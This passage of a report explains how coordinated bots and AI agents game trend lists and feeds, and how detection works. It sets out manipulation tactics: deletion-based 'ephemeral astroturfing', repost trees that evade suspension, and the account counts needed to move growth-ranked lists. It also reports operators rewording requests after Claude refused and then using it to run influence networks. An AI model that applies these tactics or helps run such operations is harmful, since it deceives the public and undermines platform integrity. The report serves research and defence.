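# How automated accounts and AI agents coordinate to shape online trends, and how coordination is detected

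## What is collusion among automated accounts, and how does a topic come to trend?

Social media platforms rank posts in a feed, and many also publish a trend list of topics they judge to be rising in popularity. Both depend heavily on what accounts do (post, vote, view, reply), so anyone who runs enough accounts can produce that activity on demand. Collusion among automated accounts is hidden coordination to produce it. Software runs the accounts, wholly or partly, and their operators conceal that the accounts act together and gain something the platform's rules are meant to prevent, usually the appearance of popularity.

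Automated accounts are commonly called social bots. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2015) defines a social bot as an algorithm that automatically produces content and interacts with people on social media, trying to emulate and possibly alter their behaviour. This report uses the term more broadly, for any account whose posts and reactions come wholly or partly from software, since many operators write some posts by hand and automate the rest. Many bots do useful work, such as relaying news or answering customers, but the paper warns that bots can also make a claim look widely endorsed whether or not it is true. It cites a bot campaign that simulated a sustained discussion of Cynk, an obscure technology company. Automatic trading programs picked up the discussion and traded heavily in the stock, and the company's market value rose 200-fold, to 5 billion dollars,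 before trading stopped. The evidence is a press report, and nobody can say how much of the rise the bots caused. The same mechanism matters for trends, where one program can produce a signal of interest and another responds as if the interest were real.

### One controller or several

A single bot has trouble looking like a crowd, so an operator who wants that effect needs a group of accounts. These groups differ in who controls them. In the simplest case, one person, firm or government office runs every account and decides what they all promote. Security researchers often call such accounts Sybils.

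A federation is a group of agents or operators that work toward a shared aim while each keeps control of its own actions. For example, three marketing agencies with two hundred bots each might agree to promote one another's clients. Any agency can bargain, hold back or leave, and none can give orders to another's bots. Six hundred bots with a single owner are not a federation, because that owner controls them all. The two arrangements may look identical from outside, because a platform's logs record accounts but often contain little information about who owns them.

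Researchers seldom use "federation" in this sense; in social networking, the word normally refers to separately run servers that exchange posts. They mostly write "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", which does not specify who owns the accounts. The phrase combines two properties that often occur separately. Accounts coordinate when their actions depend on one another. Fans who agree to post a singer's birthday hashtag at eight in the evening are coordinating, as are activists who share a list of politicians to tag, but neither group is deceiving anyone. Accounts are inauthentic when their identity or origin is false. A lone bot that poses as a nurse is inauthentic, even though it does not coordinate with other accounts.

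Collusion requires more than coordination. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines it as two or more agents secretly coordinating to benefit themselves at the expense of others, against the rules the system's designer intended. By that definition, the singer's fans do not collude. A company that secretly pays two hundred people to praise its product from their own accounts does collude with them, even though the scheme uses no bots or fake profiles. The company is also astroturfing, which means making organised activity look like spontaneous support from many independent people.

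The definition doesn't fit well when one owner runs six hundred scripts, because the owner has nobody to collude with. The word still makes sense when applied to the accounts. The ranking counts each account as a separate user, so the owner can deceptively pass off one person's activity as that of many.

Collusion is explicit when the members exchange messages or take orders, and tacit when they only watch one another and adapt. For example, two operators who have never been in touch may each notice that the other's bots boost a certain hashtag, find that joining in benefits them, and continue, leaving no messages for an investigator to find.

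### What a language model adds

A scripted bot follows fixed instructions, such as reposting whatever a given account posts or publishing a prepared sentence at noon. Scripts could be fairly elaborate even a decade ago. Ferrara and colleagues describe bots that searched the web for material, posted at the hours people usually do and answered questions. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the actions, usually with a memory of earlier ones.

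Ren and colleagues built their system on OASIS, an open-source social media simulator that offers 23 kinds of action and supports up to a million simulated users. At each time step, a recommendation system shows an agent some posts, and the model picks an action based on the agent's memory. The model then assesses the action's results and stores that assessment, which shapes later choices. Accounts running one script tend to post the same sentence, but agents with a shared goal can word every post differently, and some may reply while others share or stay silent.

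The same simulation shows how easily the terms blur. In one version, a leader agent sets tasks and broadcasts them to the group. In the other, there is no leader, and each agent spots its partners' posts, for instance by an embedded identity marker, and decides for itself whether to boost them. This second version is not quite a federation, because the researchers gave every malicious agent the same goal, so there are no separate owners whose interests could diverge. It is not quite tacit either, because members could share information inside the group. Leaderless groups of AI-controlled accounts are closer to what some researchers call a swarm, whose accounts also keep lasting identities, vary their content and adapt with little human oversight.

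### How a trend list picks its topics

In 2010, users of Twitter (now X) suspected the company of keeping #wikileaks off its trend list. Twitter answered that a topic makes the list when its volume of posts rises quickly relative to an average day. #wikileaks had plenty of posts, but the volume was not rising fast enough. X's help pages still describe trends as subjects of current interest, as opposed to long-running or daily favourites, and add that the number of posts is only one factor.

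X's *Trends Recommendations* describes how X's software identifies trending phrases. The software splits posts into phrases, often the names of people, places or organisations, and combines them with facts about the author, such as location and account age. It removes posts from accounts that X does not consider credible, such as new accounts with few followers. It then counts each remaining phrase over several lengths of time and passes the counts to "statistical algorithms", which score how strongly the phrase is trending.

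Millions of phrases a day reach this stage. To choose among them for a particular user, X adds the trend score to a score for how well the topic matches the user's interests, giving the match 50% more weight. Without knowing the scales of the two scores, nobody can tell which has more influence in practice. Machine-learning models then rank the remaining topics to maximise engagement. Users can also open a list of trends for a place, which X does not tailor to them. This list is presumably the better target for an operator who wants to reach strangers, because topics don't have to match a user's interests to appear on it.

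A trending list is easier to manipulate if it ranks topics by growth rather than size, because a small topic needs few extra posts to grow quickly. In an invented example, an established subject rises from 10,000 mentions an hour to 12,000, while a new hashtag rises from 5 to 500. The subject has grown by 20% and the hashtag a hundredfold, though the hashtag has only one twenty-fourth as many mentions. Which one ranks higher depends largely on how the list measures growth. The table applies four plausible rules to this example, none of which X has confirmed using.

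| Scoring rule | Established subject | New hashtag | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| New count divided by old count | 1.2 | 100 | Hashtag |
| Rise in standard deviations, if mentions arrive independently | 20 | 221 | Hashtag |
| New count minus old count | 2,000 | 495 | Subject |
| Ratio, after adding 10,000 to every count | 1.10 | 1.05 | Subject |

The second rule divides the rise by the square root of the old count, which is roughly how much a count of independent events varies by chance. This test is more careful than the plain ratio, but the hashtag still wins easily. The fourth rule adds a constant to every count so that tiny baselines no longer produce enormous ratios. In this example, the subject overtakes the hashtag once the constant passes about 3,300. However, adding the constant also delays genuine breaking news, which also begins with a handful of posts.

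The hashtag needed 495 extra mentions. If the list counts posts, fifty accounts that post ten times each are enough. If it counts distinct accounts, the operator needs 495 of them, because repeat posts from the same account don't add to the count. Either way, a few hundred accounts can move a hashtag up a list that ranks topics by proportional growth.

X does not disclose its formula, baseline or threshold, or whether it counts posts or accounts, so the example cannot show how much activity it would take to get a topic onto X's actual list. The credibility filter makes this harder. Several hundred accounts opened last week, with no followers, should contribute nothing, which gives operators a reason to acquire older accounts, as the people behind fake trends in Turkey did.

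YouTube runs trending charts for categories such as music videos and film trailers, updates them about every half hour and shows everyone in a country the same charts. Its published signals include the view count, how fast the count is growing, the age of the video and where the views come from, including sources outside YouTube. Views from advertisements do not count. YouTube also compares a video with other recent uploads from the same channel, so a small channel should need far fewer views to stand out than a large one. YouTube does not publish the weights of these signals, so outsiders cannot tell how much each one matters.

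### How a feed orders its posts

Feeds rank individual posts, and X has published much more about how its feed does this. According to X (2026), a model for its default feed, For You, predicts how likely a given user is to respond to a post in each of about fifteen ways, including a like, a reply, a repost, a block and a report. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for blocks and reports, and adds the results to get the post's score.

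The score depends on how likely a particular user is to like or share the post, not on how many likes and shares it has already received, as a researcher points out in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). A purchased like therefore adds no fixed number of points. It helps only if it changes the model's predictions for other users, and it is unclear how easily a group of bots can do that.

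X describes a separate step that lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author. This favours groups, because a hundred accounts that each post less often can avoid the penalty a single prolific account would get.

Researchers complained to Engadget that the January 2026 release of the code left out the weights and the training data. X has since addressed the first complaint by publishing the weights, along with its filters, in August 2026, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, reports that users can now check whether the platform has restricted their content. All of this concerns the feed, and X's description of the trend list is still the outline given above.

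Forums in the style of Reddit work from votes, and for one of them the whole formula is public. Lemmy's *Ranking Algorithm* documents an open-source forum program that ranks a post, apart from a constant multiplier, by

$$\frac{\log(\max(1,\ 3 + \text{score}))}{(\text{hours} + 2)^{1.8}}$$

where the score is upvotes minus downvotes and the hours run from submission. The logarithm makes early votes worth the most: by Lemmy's own rule of thumb, the first ten count for as much as the next hundred. The denominator punishes age severely. Put numbers in, and a one-hour-old post with a score of 10 ranks more than twice as high as a six-hour-old post with a score of 1,000. To draw level, the older post would need a score above three million. A dozen accounts that vote in the first hour can thus do what thousands of later voters cannot, at least until the new post ages in its turn.

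Reddit's "hot" order once worked on a similar principle. *Sorting*, mitodl's developers' note from an MIT project that reused Reddit's code, says a post needs ten times the net votes of one 12.5 hours newer to stay above it. Reddit's current formula is proprietary, so outsiders have to infer it from the site's behaviour.

Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, studied what predicts whether a post stays near the top of r/popular, Reddit's site-wide feed of busy posts. They recorded the feed's top 100 every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023 and sampled 10,000 posts. Posts with twice as many votes in the previous ten minutes had 161% higher odds of still being in the top 50 at the next reading. Posts with twice as many total comments had 92% higher odds, and posts twice as old had 39% lower odds. Oddly, posts with twice the net score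 had 48% lower odds, which Chan and colleagues suspect reflects some influence they could not observe.

These are correlations, in data now almost four years old, and they run in both directions. Votes and comments help a post climb, and a higher rank brings more votes and comments. Chan and colleagues also found that activity fell sharply below rank 80. If rank causes even part of that drop, a group of bots needs to supply only the early votes that lift a post above rank 80, and organic accounts, which have no part in the operation, will supply many of the later votes.

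## How do groups of accounts push a topic into the trends?

A group of accounts can influence a ranking only through the signals the ranking uses, so each common pattern of amplification mainly increases one signal: mentions of a phrase, reposts, replies or views. Researchers know most about fake trends, mainly from studies of Twitter in Turkey, where bots created tens of thousands of them.

### Hashtag flooding

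Some groups of accounts flood a hashtag, posting it in bulk to exploit the volume of mentions, with little concern for what else each post says. In *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2021) examined how about 2,010 Turkish trends began, choosing one at random for each day from 2013 to 2019. About 160 opened with posts that held only the hashtag, the hashtag plus random characters, or a remark that would suit any hashtag, such as a call to make it trend. Another 119 opened with stock sentences, including famous quotations and chopped-up passages from novels, with the hashtag inserted at an arbitrary point. The repetition makes these posts easy to recognise, and operators had largely abandoned them by early 2017.

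Flooding can also make a topic seem to have support in many places. Posts about the fake trends in the Turkish data made up 25% of all the posts studied but 78% of those with a location tag. Elmas and colleagues followed several thousand bots for a week and found 384 that posted from at least two places. According to their tags, these accounts travelled an average of 24,582 km that week. The operators presumably believed that Twitter favoured topics with support across the country, though nobody outside the company could confirm that it did.

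The number of posts may matter less than who writes them. For *Twitter Trends Manipulation* (2017), Zhang, Ruan and colleagues collected 69 million tweets from 5 million accounts between June and September 2013 and tested which kinds of activity went together with trending. They chose 11 hashtags with no link to the news, such as #ifwedate, and used a classifier to predict from six hours of activity whether a hashtag was trending at the end of that period. Guessing would have been right half the time. The classifier was most accurate when it used the combined follower count of the participating accounts or the number of tweets those accounts had posted in their lifetimes. The number of tweets about the topic and the number of accounts came next. Mentions of other users, which included reposts, predicted trending poorly, with 68% accuracy at best.

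If Twitter's algorithm did favour accounts with many followers and a long history, an operator would gain more by hijacking established accounts than by opening new ones. The study is weak evidence that the algorithm favours such accounts, because combined followers rise whenever more accounts join in, so the measures overlap. It also covered only eleven hashtags, and the researchers trained and tested the classifier on the same ones.

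Yubao Zhang and colleagues also looked for manipulation directly, in the hashtag #ThrowbackThursday. They predicted the number of tweets in each half hour from the numbers just before it. The prediction explained 70.5% of the variation, or 99.5% when they left out one large spike. They attributed the spike to manipulation because they found no news event that explained it, but it could also have been ordinary use, since people use the hashtag every Thursday. About two months later, Twitter had suspended only 118 of the 4,055 accounts in the spike.

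### Posting at the same moment, then deleting

Trend lists favor fast-growing topics, so groups of accounts can exploit them by posting about a topic at the same time. Operators in Turkey combined this tactic with a flaw in Twitter's algorithm, which kept counting deleted posts. Elmas and colleagues call the combination ephemeral astroturfing.

The researchers used a decoy account to confirm how it worked. Fake trends were advertising a service that offered free followers, and the researchers suspected that the service was collecting passwords to recruit accounts. They signed up a new account and gave the service its login details. Over the next six months, someone else used the account to post and quickly delete 563 tweets, each containing a phrase that was about to trend. The rest of the text was unrelated Turkish words, in one typical case meaning "to organize milk frost deposit panel".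 Random words repeat less than stock sentences, which probably helped the tweets get past spam filters.

Elmas and colleagues define an attack on a phrase as a set of posts $T$ that contain it, where post $i$ appears at time $p_i$ and its author deletes it at time $d_i$, such that

$$|T|>\kappa,\qquad \max_i p_i-\min_i p_i<\alpha_p,\qquad \max_i d_i-\min_i d_i<\alpha_d,\qquad d_i-p_i<\theta \ \text{ for every } i.$$

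The definition requires many short-lived posts that appear at almost the same time, disappear at almost the same time, and contain prepared or machine-generated text. In the attacks that the researchers labelled by hand, the posts usually appeared within a few minutes of one another and lasted less than ten minutes.

To find more attacks, the researchers used the Internet Archive's copy of a 1% sample of all tweets, which also recorded deletions. They classed a trend as fake if the sample held at least four deleted random-word posts about it (equivalent to roughly 400 across all of Twitter) and if more than 45% of its random-word posts had been deleted. They tested the rule on 851 hand-labelled trends that they had not used to build it. Every trend it flagged was fake, and it found 98.9% of the fakes. The rule can be this accurate only because the pattern is so unusual. A version that ignored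 the vocabulary and relied mostly on deletions still reached an F1 score of 97.8%.

Between June 2015 and September 2019, the rule identified 19,485 fake trends and 108,682 accounts that had promoted them. Many phrases trended on several days, and counting each day separately gives 32,895 fake trends.

The study's best-known figures cover only eleven weeks and the highest-ranked trends. EPFL's *Mass scale manipulation of Twitter Trends discovered* (2021), a press release from the Swiss university where the researchers worked, reports that 47% of local trends in Turkey and 20% of global trends were fake. Both figures are for 18 June to 1 September 2019. The first is the daily average for Turkey's top five trends, and the share in Turkey's top ten was 27%. The second is for the worldwide top ten, where the fake trends came from the attacks in Turkey. Istanbul's mayoral election was rerun during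 those weeks, and the fake share of Turkey's top five peaked at 68% four days before the vote. Across the top 50 and the whole period since June 2015, the rule classed only 6.6% of Turkish trends as fake. All of these figures are probably too low, because a 1% sample misses many attacks.

There is good evidence that the bots created these trends rather than joining them. Elmas and colleagues recorded the trend lists every five minutes during the summer of 2019 and compared them with sampled tweets. For 71% of 1,650 fake trends, the bots had deleted all their posts before the phrase reached the list. In 91% of cases, posts deleted the same day made up at least half of the discussion before the phrase trended. A fake trend typically appeared about five minutes after the posts that caused it, compared with 63 minutes for other trends. Most fake trends entered in the top five, and they stayed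 on the list for a median of 105 minutes, compared with 60 for other trends that entered in the top ten, although later attacks or real users may have prolonged some.

The researchers estimate that 94.8% of attacks succeeded. This is probably too high, because an attack with far fewer than 400 posts would rarely have four in the sample, so many small failed attacks would be missed.

### Whose accounts the operators used

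Deletion also let operators use accounts that belonged to other people. Elmas and colleagues inspected 1,031 bots that were still active in March 2019 and classed 304 as dormant except during the attacks and 157 as accounts that only reposted. Another 486 looked like ordinary people's accounts, with original posts and real conversations.

The researchers suspect that most or all of those 486 accounts were compromised, meaning that someone else controlled them alongside their owners. Many of the owners openly backed the opposition, yet 43 accounts in the group had posted and deleted a hashtag professing love for President Erdoğan, which supports this suspicion. The researchers also reached 13 owners outside Twitter. Some did not know that their accounts belonged to a botnet. Others knew but felt helpless, or did not consider it a serious problem because the posts vanished so quickly. They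 kept using their accounts, which made enforcement awkward because suspending an account would punish the victim.

The people who wanted a trend were usually not the people who ran the bots. Of the about 147,000 accounts that posted about the fake trends without deleting their posts, only 817 were among the bots. Operators apparently sold trends to clients, who then filled the empty results page with their own posts. Of 6,566 fake trends from 2019, 2,131 advertised something illicit, mostly betting sites, 1,219 appealed to the government for things like jobs or pardons, and 802 were political. The researchers grouped the bots by the attacks they had shared and found that one group had promoted 80 trends for the main opposition party and 80 for the governing party. They concluded that at most four operators, each with a separate stock of accounts, were active in September 2019, so the trends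 came from a few operators with many clients rather than a federation of political supporters.

Some fake trends started arguments among the public. In September 2018, bots pushed a hashtag demanding that Syrians leave Turkey. Many people then used it, often to object, and journalists reported on it. At least five academic studies attributed the hashtag to the public, because the posts that launched it no longer existed when the researchers collected their data.

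### Purges, replacements and the state of the flaw

*Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (Elmas, 2023) describes a later dataset of 212,916 bots and 29,271 fake trends from 2015 to 2022. Elmas built most of it from the 1% sample. He added about 17,800 accounts by following 5,000 known bots in real time and collecting posts before the bots deleted them.

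Twitter removed or locked these accounts in large batches. Elmas counts six purges since June 2018 in one place and seven in another. The largest, in October and November 2021, stopped more than 10,000 accounts. Even so, 59% of the bots found in the 1% sample still existed in February 2023. About 40% were gone, regardless of whether Elmas had seen them attack once or more than twenty times. This suggests that Twitter found whole batches of accounts by some shared trait, rather than picking out individual accounts for their behaviour during attacks.

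Operators quickly replaced the accounts they lost with old ones. Among the bots that Twitter had not suspended, 65% first attacked more than a year after their creation and only 14% within three months. Most accounts created in 2020 first attacked in 2021 or later, and these first attacks peaked around the purges. Operators may have held accounts in reserve or bought aged ones from a supplier. Either would make sense if Twitter gave less weight to posts from new accounts, as X now says it does.

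The purges reduced the number of fake trends for a while. On average, fake trends' share of Turkey's daily top five fell from 47% in the summer of 2019 to 11% in November 2020, though Elmas notes that lower demand during the pandemic may explain part of the fall. The share averaged 30% between January and November 2021, dropped to 10% by March 2022 after the largest purge, and had risen to 20% in November 2022.

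In February 2023, 200 bots posted a phrase accusing Elon Musk of ruining Twitter, all within the same minute. The phrase reached first place in Turkey's trends and eighth worldwide, a rare indication of how little activity was enough. An attack of this size would leave about two posts in a 1% sample, too few to meet the detection rule, so the dataset probably misses many successful attacks as well as failed ones.

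The simplest remedy would be to subtract deleted posts from the count. Reddit already ranks threads by their current votes, so withdrawing votes there should undo their effect. Elmas and colleagues reported the flaw to Twitter in July 2019 and June 2020. Twitter acknowledged the attacks but, according to EPFL, declined to make changes after the first report and did not answer follow-up messages after the second. Elmas still saw attacks in April 2023, when fake trends made up 9% to 35% of all trends, depending on the day. By then, he had also seen the method used in Brazil and the United States.

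There appears to be no public confirmation that X has since closed the flaw, nor any published measurement showing that it still works. *Attentional DoS* (2026), a paper on repeated reposting on X, mentions a 2025 study by Gopalakrishnan and colleagues that uses simultaneous posting and immediate deletion to identify coordinated campaigns. The pattern is therefore still useful to researchers, but it may no longer get topics onto X's trends list.

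### Repost rings

In a repost ring, accounts repeatedly repost one another's messages, or a client's, to raise the repost count and make the messages look widely shared. Yu (2013) studied Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and found that reposts contributed much more to trends there than on Twitter. Most trends on Sina Weibo came from continuous reposting by a small percentage of fraudulent accounts.

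How many accounts a ring needs depends on what the ranking counts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *The Rise of Social Botnets*, bought 1,000 Twitter accounts for 57 dollars and used them to manipulate three services that scored users' influence: Klout, Kred and Retweet Rank. Companies used such scores, for example, to decide whom to offer free products. The researchers gave each target a total of 100 reposts a day from one, ten or a hundred bots. Kred and Retweet Rank produced the same scores in all three cases, but Klout gave higher scores to targets with more distinct reposters.

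With 1,000 reposts a day, a target with no influence score could reach the top tenth of users on all three scoring services within two days. Twitter suspended none of the accounts involved. The services scored users' influence rather than listing trends, so the results apply to trends only by analogy.

Reposts by coordinated accounts do not always spread a message to other users. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) analysed chains of reposts that included both coordinated and other accounts. Links between coordinated accounts and others never made up more than about half of the links in a chain, however many coordinated accounts it included. An operator who keeps adding accounts will therefore eventually add mostly reposts among their own accounts.

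### Repost trees

In a repost tree, a root account writes a message, a layer of accounts reposts it, and further layers repost it from them. To other users, the message appears to be spreading from person to person. The tree put mainly the root account at risk, because Twitter at the time punished accounts that originated spam but usually spared those that reposted it.

Jinxue Zhang and colleagues tested this gap on Twitter. In the comparison condition, three groups of 100 bots posted independently. Every hour, each bot published its own text with the same malicious link as the rest of its group. Twitter suspended all the bots in the three groups within two, five and six hours, respectively.

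The researchers then arranged 111 bots in a tree, with one root, ten accounts below it and a hundred below those. The root posted a malicious link every hour, and the other 110 reposted it after short random delays. Twitter suspended the root after six hours on average but none of the other accounts. The researchers replaced the root and repeated the test, with the same result in all five rounds. The reposting accounts also avoided suspension in ten more rounds with one message a day. Groups of 2, 40 and 100 bots gave similar results.

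Authorship may not fully explain this striking difference. The independent bots posted almost simultaneously, while those in the tree waited a little, so timing could have contributed. The experiment shows that the accounts survived, but not that anyone saw their messages. To protect the public, the researchers kept their bots from following real users and deleted the posts afterwards. Twitter's enforcement may have changed a lot in the decade since.

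A tree is slower than simultaneous posting. In the researchers' simulations, which used realistic gaps between reposts, the message reached the average follower after a delay on the order of hours. Independent posting had no delay but lost every account. The better arrangement depended on how heavily the simulation weighted speed against keeping followers. A delay of hours is a serious disadvantage on a trend list that rewards sudden growth, so a tree seems better suited to spreading a link or boosting a single post.

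The researchers also proposed a way to close the gap. Each time account $v$ reposts spam, its score $s_v$ increases according to its distance from the source:

$$s_v \leftarrow s_v+\gamma^{d}$$

Here, $d$ is the number of reposting steps from the root and $\gamma$ is a number no greater than 1. The platform suspends an account once its score reaches 1. The root has $d=0$, so it reaches that threshold after a single message. With $\gamma=0.7$, an account one step away gains 0.7 per repost and reaches the threshold on its second repost, while an account two steps away gains 0.49 and reaches it on its third. In a simulation with 400 bots and 6,000 ordinary users, this rule removed nearly all the bots in about five rounds and suspended very few ordinary users. The rule assumes that the platform can recognise the original message as spam, which is much easier for a malicious link than for a political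 slogan.

### Coordinated replies and inflated views

Coordinated replies make a post look as though it has started a discussion. They exploit rankings that respond to comments, as Reddit's appears to.

Operators have had software to push topics into the trends for years. The Record's *Russian government procured powerful botnet to shift social media trending topics* describes SANA, a control panel that the security firm Nisos reconstructed from documents stolen from a Russian contractor. The panel created fake accounts and let an operator schedule their likes, comments and reposts around an invented news event, and choose whether a group of accounts reacted positively, negatively or indifferently. The documents indicate that someone used the tool throughout 2018, but don't establish whether any of its events trended.

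Inflating view counts exploits rankings that use views, such as YouTube's charts. This is difficult for outsiders to investigate because a view leaves no public record of who watched.

Alliance4Europe's *X-ploitation* (2025) describes a network on X in which some accounts posted child sexual abuse material and others amplified those posts. Many of the posts had more than 20,000 or 30,000 views and over 200 fake comments. The investigators could tell that the comments were fake, but found it difficult to estimate how many of the views were real. The network had been active since at least May 2025, and X appeared to have contained it by late July.

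### What is known about 2025 and 2026

Recent cases show that groups still use these methods, but not how many trends they create. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) found groups of accounts that published identical political content, in one case within five minutes of one another. Some accounts had inflated follower counts, which suggested that someone had bought followers to make the accounts look established. Neither this study nor the X investigation measured whether the accounts affected a trend list, and there seems to be no recent equivalent of the Turkish figures.

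One reason is that outsiders can see less than they used to. In *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026) examined 43 information operations that Twitter took down between 2018 and 2021 to see which apps the accounts had used to post through Twitter's API, the interface that lets outside software control an account. Adding this information improved detection modestly but consistently. X has since removed this information from public data. The loss would matter less for attacks like those in Turkey, where the bots' posts came from Twitter's official apps, but the Turkish studies depended on public records of deleted posts.

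Large numbers of accounts can also fail to attract attention. In 2026, X blamed Chinese bots for stirring up opposition to data centres in the United States. A researcher at Clemson University checked the accounts and found that most had received no engagement, as Stan (2026) reports in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*.

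## What have operations run with AI looked like so far?

The Turkish attacks needed little more than scripts, other people's passwords and random words. A language model can write in a different style for each account and hold conversations, so some researchers expect groups of accounts that use these models to become far harder to recognise. Companies and researchers have exposed more than a dozen operations that used language models. In most of them, the model wrote material and people ran the campaign. Only one public case clearly shows a model deciding what each account should do.

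### The definition of a malicious swarm

A much-discussed warning comes from Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science* by 22 researchers. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

- keeps lasting identities and a memory;
- coordinates toward shared goals while varying its tone and content;
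- adapts in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and people's reactions;
- needs very little human oversight; and
- can work on several platforms.

The article lists five technical advances that matter for such swarms. Agents can coordinate more loosely than under central command, adapting locally and synchronising with a central node from time to time. They can map a social network and pick out communities to infiltrate. They can vary their slang, photos and posting rhythms enough to evade detectors that look for copied text or simultaneous activity. They may improve their messages by testing many versions and spreading the most successful ones. Finally, they can stay active around the clock for long periods and become part of a community.

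Much of this is projection, and the article presents it as such. It says that one adversary "could" operate thousands of personas and that swarms "may" run millions of small experiments, and it describes the harms to democracy conditionally too. The developments it treats as documented are narrower: deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, fabricated news outlets, and the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network. That network copies articles across hundreds of web domains, apparently so that AI developers' crawlers will collect them as training data. None of these examples is a swarm under the article's own definition.

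Schroeder and colleagues also cite the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They treat this as an example of the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. But if the operation's main problem was finding an audience, producing posts with less labour would not necessarily solve it.

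### From written posts to chosen actions

An early case is fox8, a network of more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts that Yang and Menczer described in 2023. According to the Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, the accounts promoted suspicious cryptocurrency and news websites, using ChatGPT to write posts, adding stolen images, and replying to and reposting one another. Their coordination exposed them, but software designed to recognise machine-written text could not tell them from people. The Observatory's summary gives no figure for the network's reach and does not identify its operator. It is also unclear whether ChatGPT chose which posts to amplify or only wrote the text.

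Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, banned a commercial operator who used Claude to run over a hundred accounts on X and Facebook, according to its report *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025). Claude decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts, based on the account's political persona and the client's aims. It also wrote the comments, kept each persona consistent across platforms, wrote prompts for image generators and judged the results. The operator built the system and kept a separate set of political messages for each client.

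The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, a figure that reflects the bots' activity more than their influence. The operator preferred long-term engagement and moderate political views to going viral, and nothing went viral. Trend lists favor sudden bursts of activity, so an operation like this is poorly suited to forcing a topic onto one. Anthropic thought the messages resembled those of state campaigns but did not confirm a link to any government.

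### Nine operations that used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine more influence operations from December 2025 to August 2026. It rates most of them on the six-category Breakout Scale. In Category One, content stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure.

The operation closest to the business of fake popularity was a platform for manipulating elections, aimed mainly at Malaysia. Anthropic traced it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it. The platform managed about a thousand fake X accounts, which behaved normally for a while before joining a campaign. Its operators used Claude to build this system and tools for targeting voters in each of Malaysia's 222 constituencies. They could also set how many artificial views a target would receive, and one request was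 for a million views on the prime minister's account.

The platform's dashboards recorded millions of likes and views for one senior official. These are the operators' own figures, and a company that sells fake engagement has reason to exaggerate. Anthropic found no sign that the content had spread to real communities and rated the operation Category Two. It says Claude helped engineer and run the network, but it describes dashboards and adjustable settings, not a model choosing each account's next move. People still picked the targets, and when Claude refused their requests, they reworded them and continued.

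Another operation, which Anthropic linked to the exiled opposition group People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), relied on a shared AI agent called Viktor. Each workspace on the agent's platform had its own long-term memory files, where users added banned words, approved sources and ways of avoiding detection. The agent could then keep producing content without a person directing each session. It also read about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts to learn his style, then impersonated him in live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operation also used an automated pipeline to run networks of Instagram accounts and coordinate when they posted.

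People remained heavily involved, with a committee to approve material and several layers of review. At least four of them worked for the group's official media outlets, but Anthropic could not establish how centrally the operation was controlled. It rated the operation Category Two and could not determine how much real engagement the amplifying accounts drew.

Anthropic notes that with a central setup, the people producing content did not need to coordinate with or even know one another. Shared memory files can give them the same instructions, which can make their output look coordinated even if an investigator finds no messages between them.

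One person in rural Bangladesh ran the most automated operation, which was also one of the simplest. The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts and used a program to request false news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts. The operation produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, all favouring the Awami League, a party that had lost power in 2024. The operator turned the text into audio and video, and another script queued videos for YouTube on a schedule set a month ahead.

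Once running, this system needed little supervision, but it could adapt little because videos made in advance can't be tailored to later reactions. Similar videos appeared on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, and Anthropic rated the operation Category Three, although it found no evidence of a wider audience. It also found no proof that the party had directed or paid for the work.

The table describes the other six operations.

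| Operation | Size | Claude's work | People's work | Reach | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political content for hire on six continents | About 70 fake news sites, 70 matching X accounts and over 250 commenting accounts | Wrote or rewrote articles in about 20 languages | Set the slant for each audience | Category Two; little engagement | LKM Company, a French advertising agency; clients unknown |
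| Political posts in Kenya | One operator; number of accounts not given | Turned talking points into batches of 50 posts | Chose the messages and hashtags | Category One | Operator unidentified; probably domestic |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | About 300 accounts | Wrote briefings, reports, UN testimony and profiles of targets | Set the doctrine and funded the accounts | Category Three | Officials of the United Arab Emirates, with high confidence |
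| Iranian state propaganda | Three operations; one used over 100 channels | Wrote plans, manuals and posts | Supplied the doctrine and source material | Category Three | Three named state institutions |
| Pro-Russian media in the Central African Republic | One Claude account, serving a radio station | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts | Chose the talking points and ran the broadcasts | Category Four | Politology, an influence branch of the Wagner Group |
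| Russian state media | Four Claude accounts | Wrote, edited and translated news copy | Selected, reviewed and published it | From about 2,000 views for one post to live broadcasts | State-owned and state-funded outlets, with high confidence |

The operations that reached the most people used radio and state media, which already had listeners and viewers. The networks of fake accounts reached far fewer. In Kenya, the operator used hashtags such as #PowerReliefKE to make praise for a minister look spontaneous, but Anthropic concluded that the posts reached no real people.

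Some of these operations still published nearly identical content, as older botnets did, even though AI models can vary their wording. On 11 September 2025, the French agency's websites published almost identical articles within three minutes of one another. On 4 June 2026, X accounts in the campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood posted nearly identical graphics under #SudanIslamists.

### Campaigns linked to China and Russia

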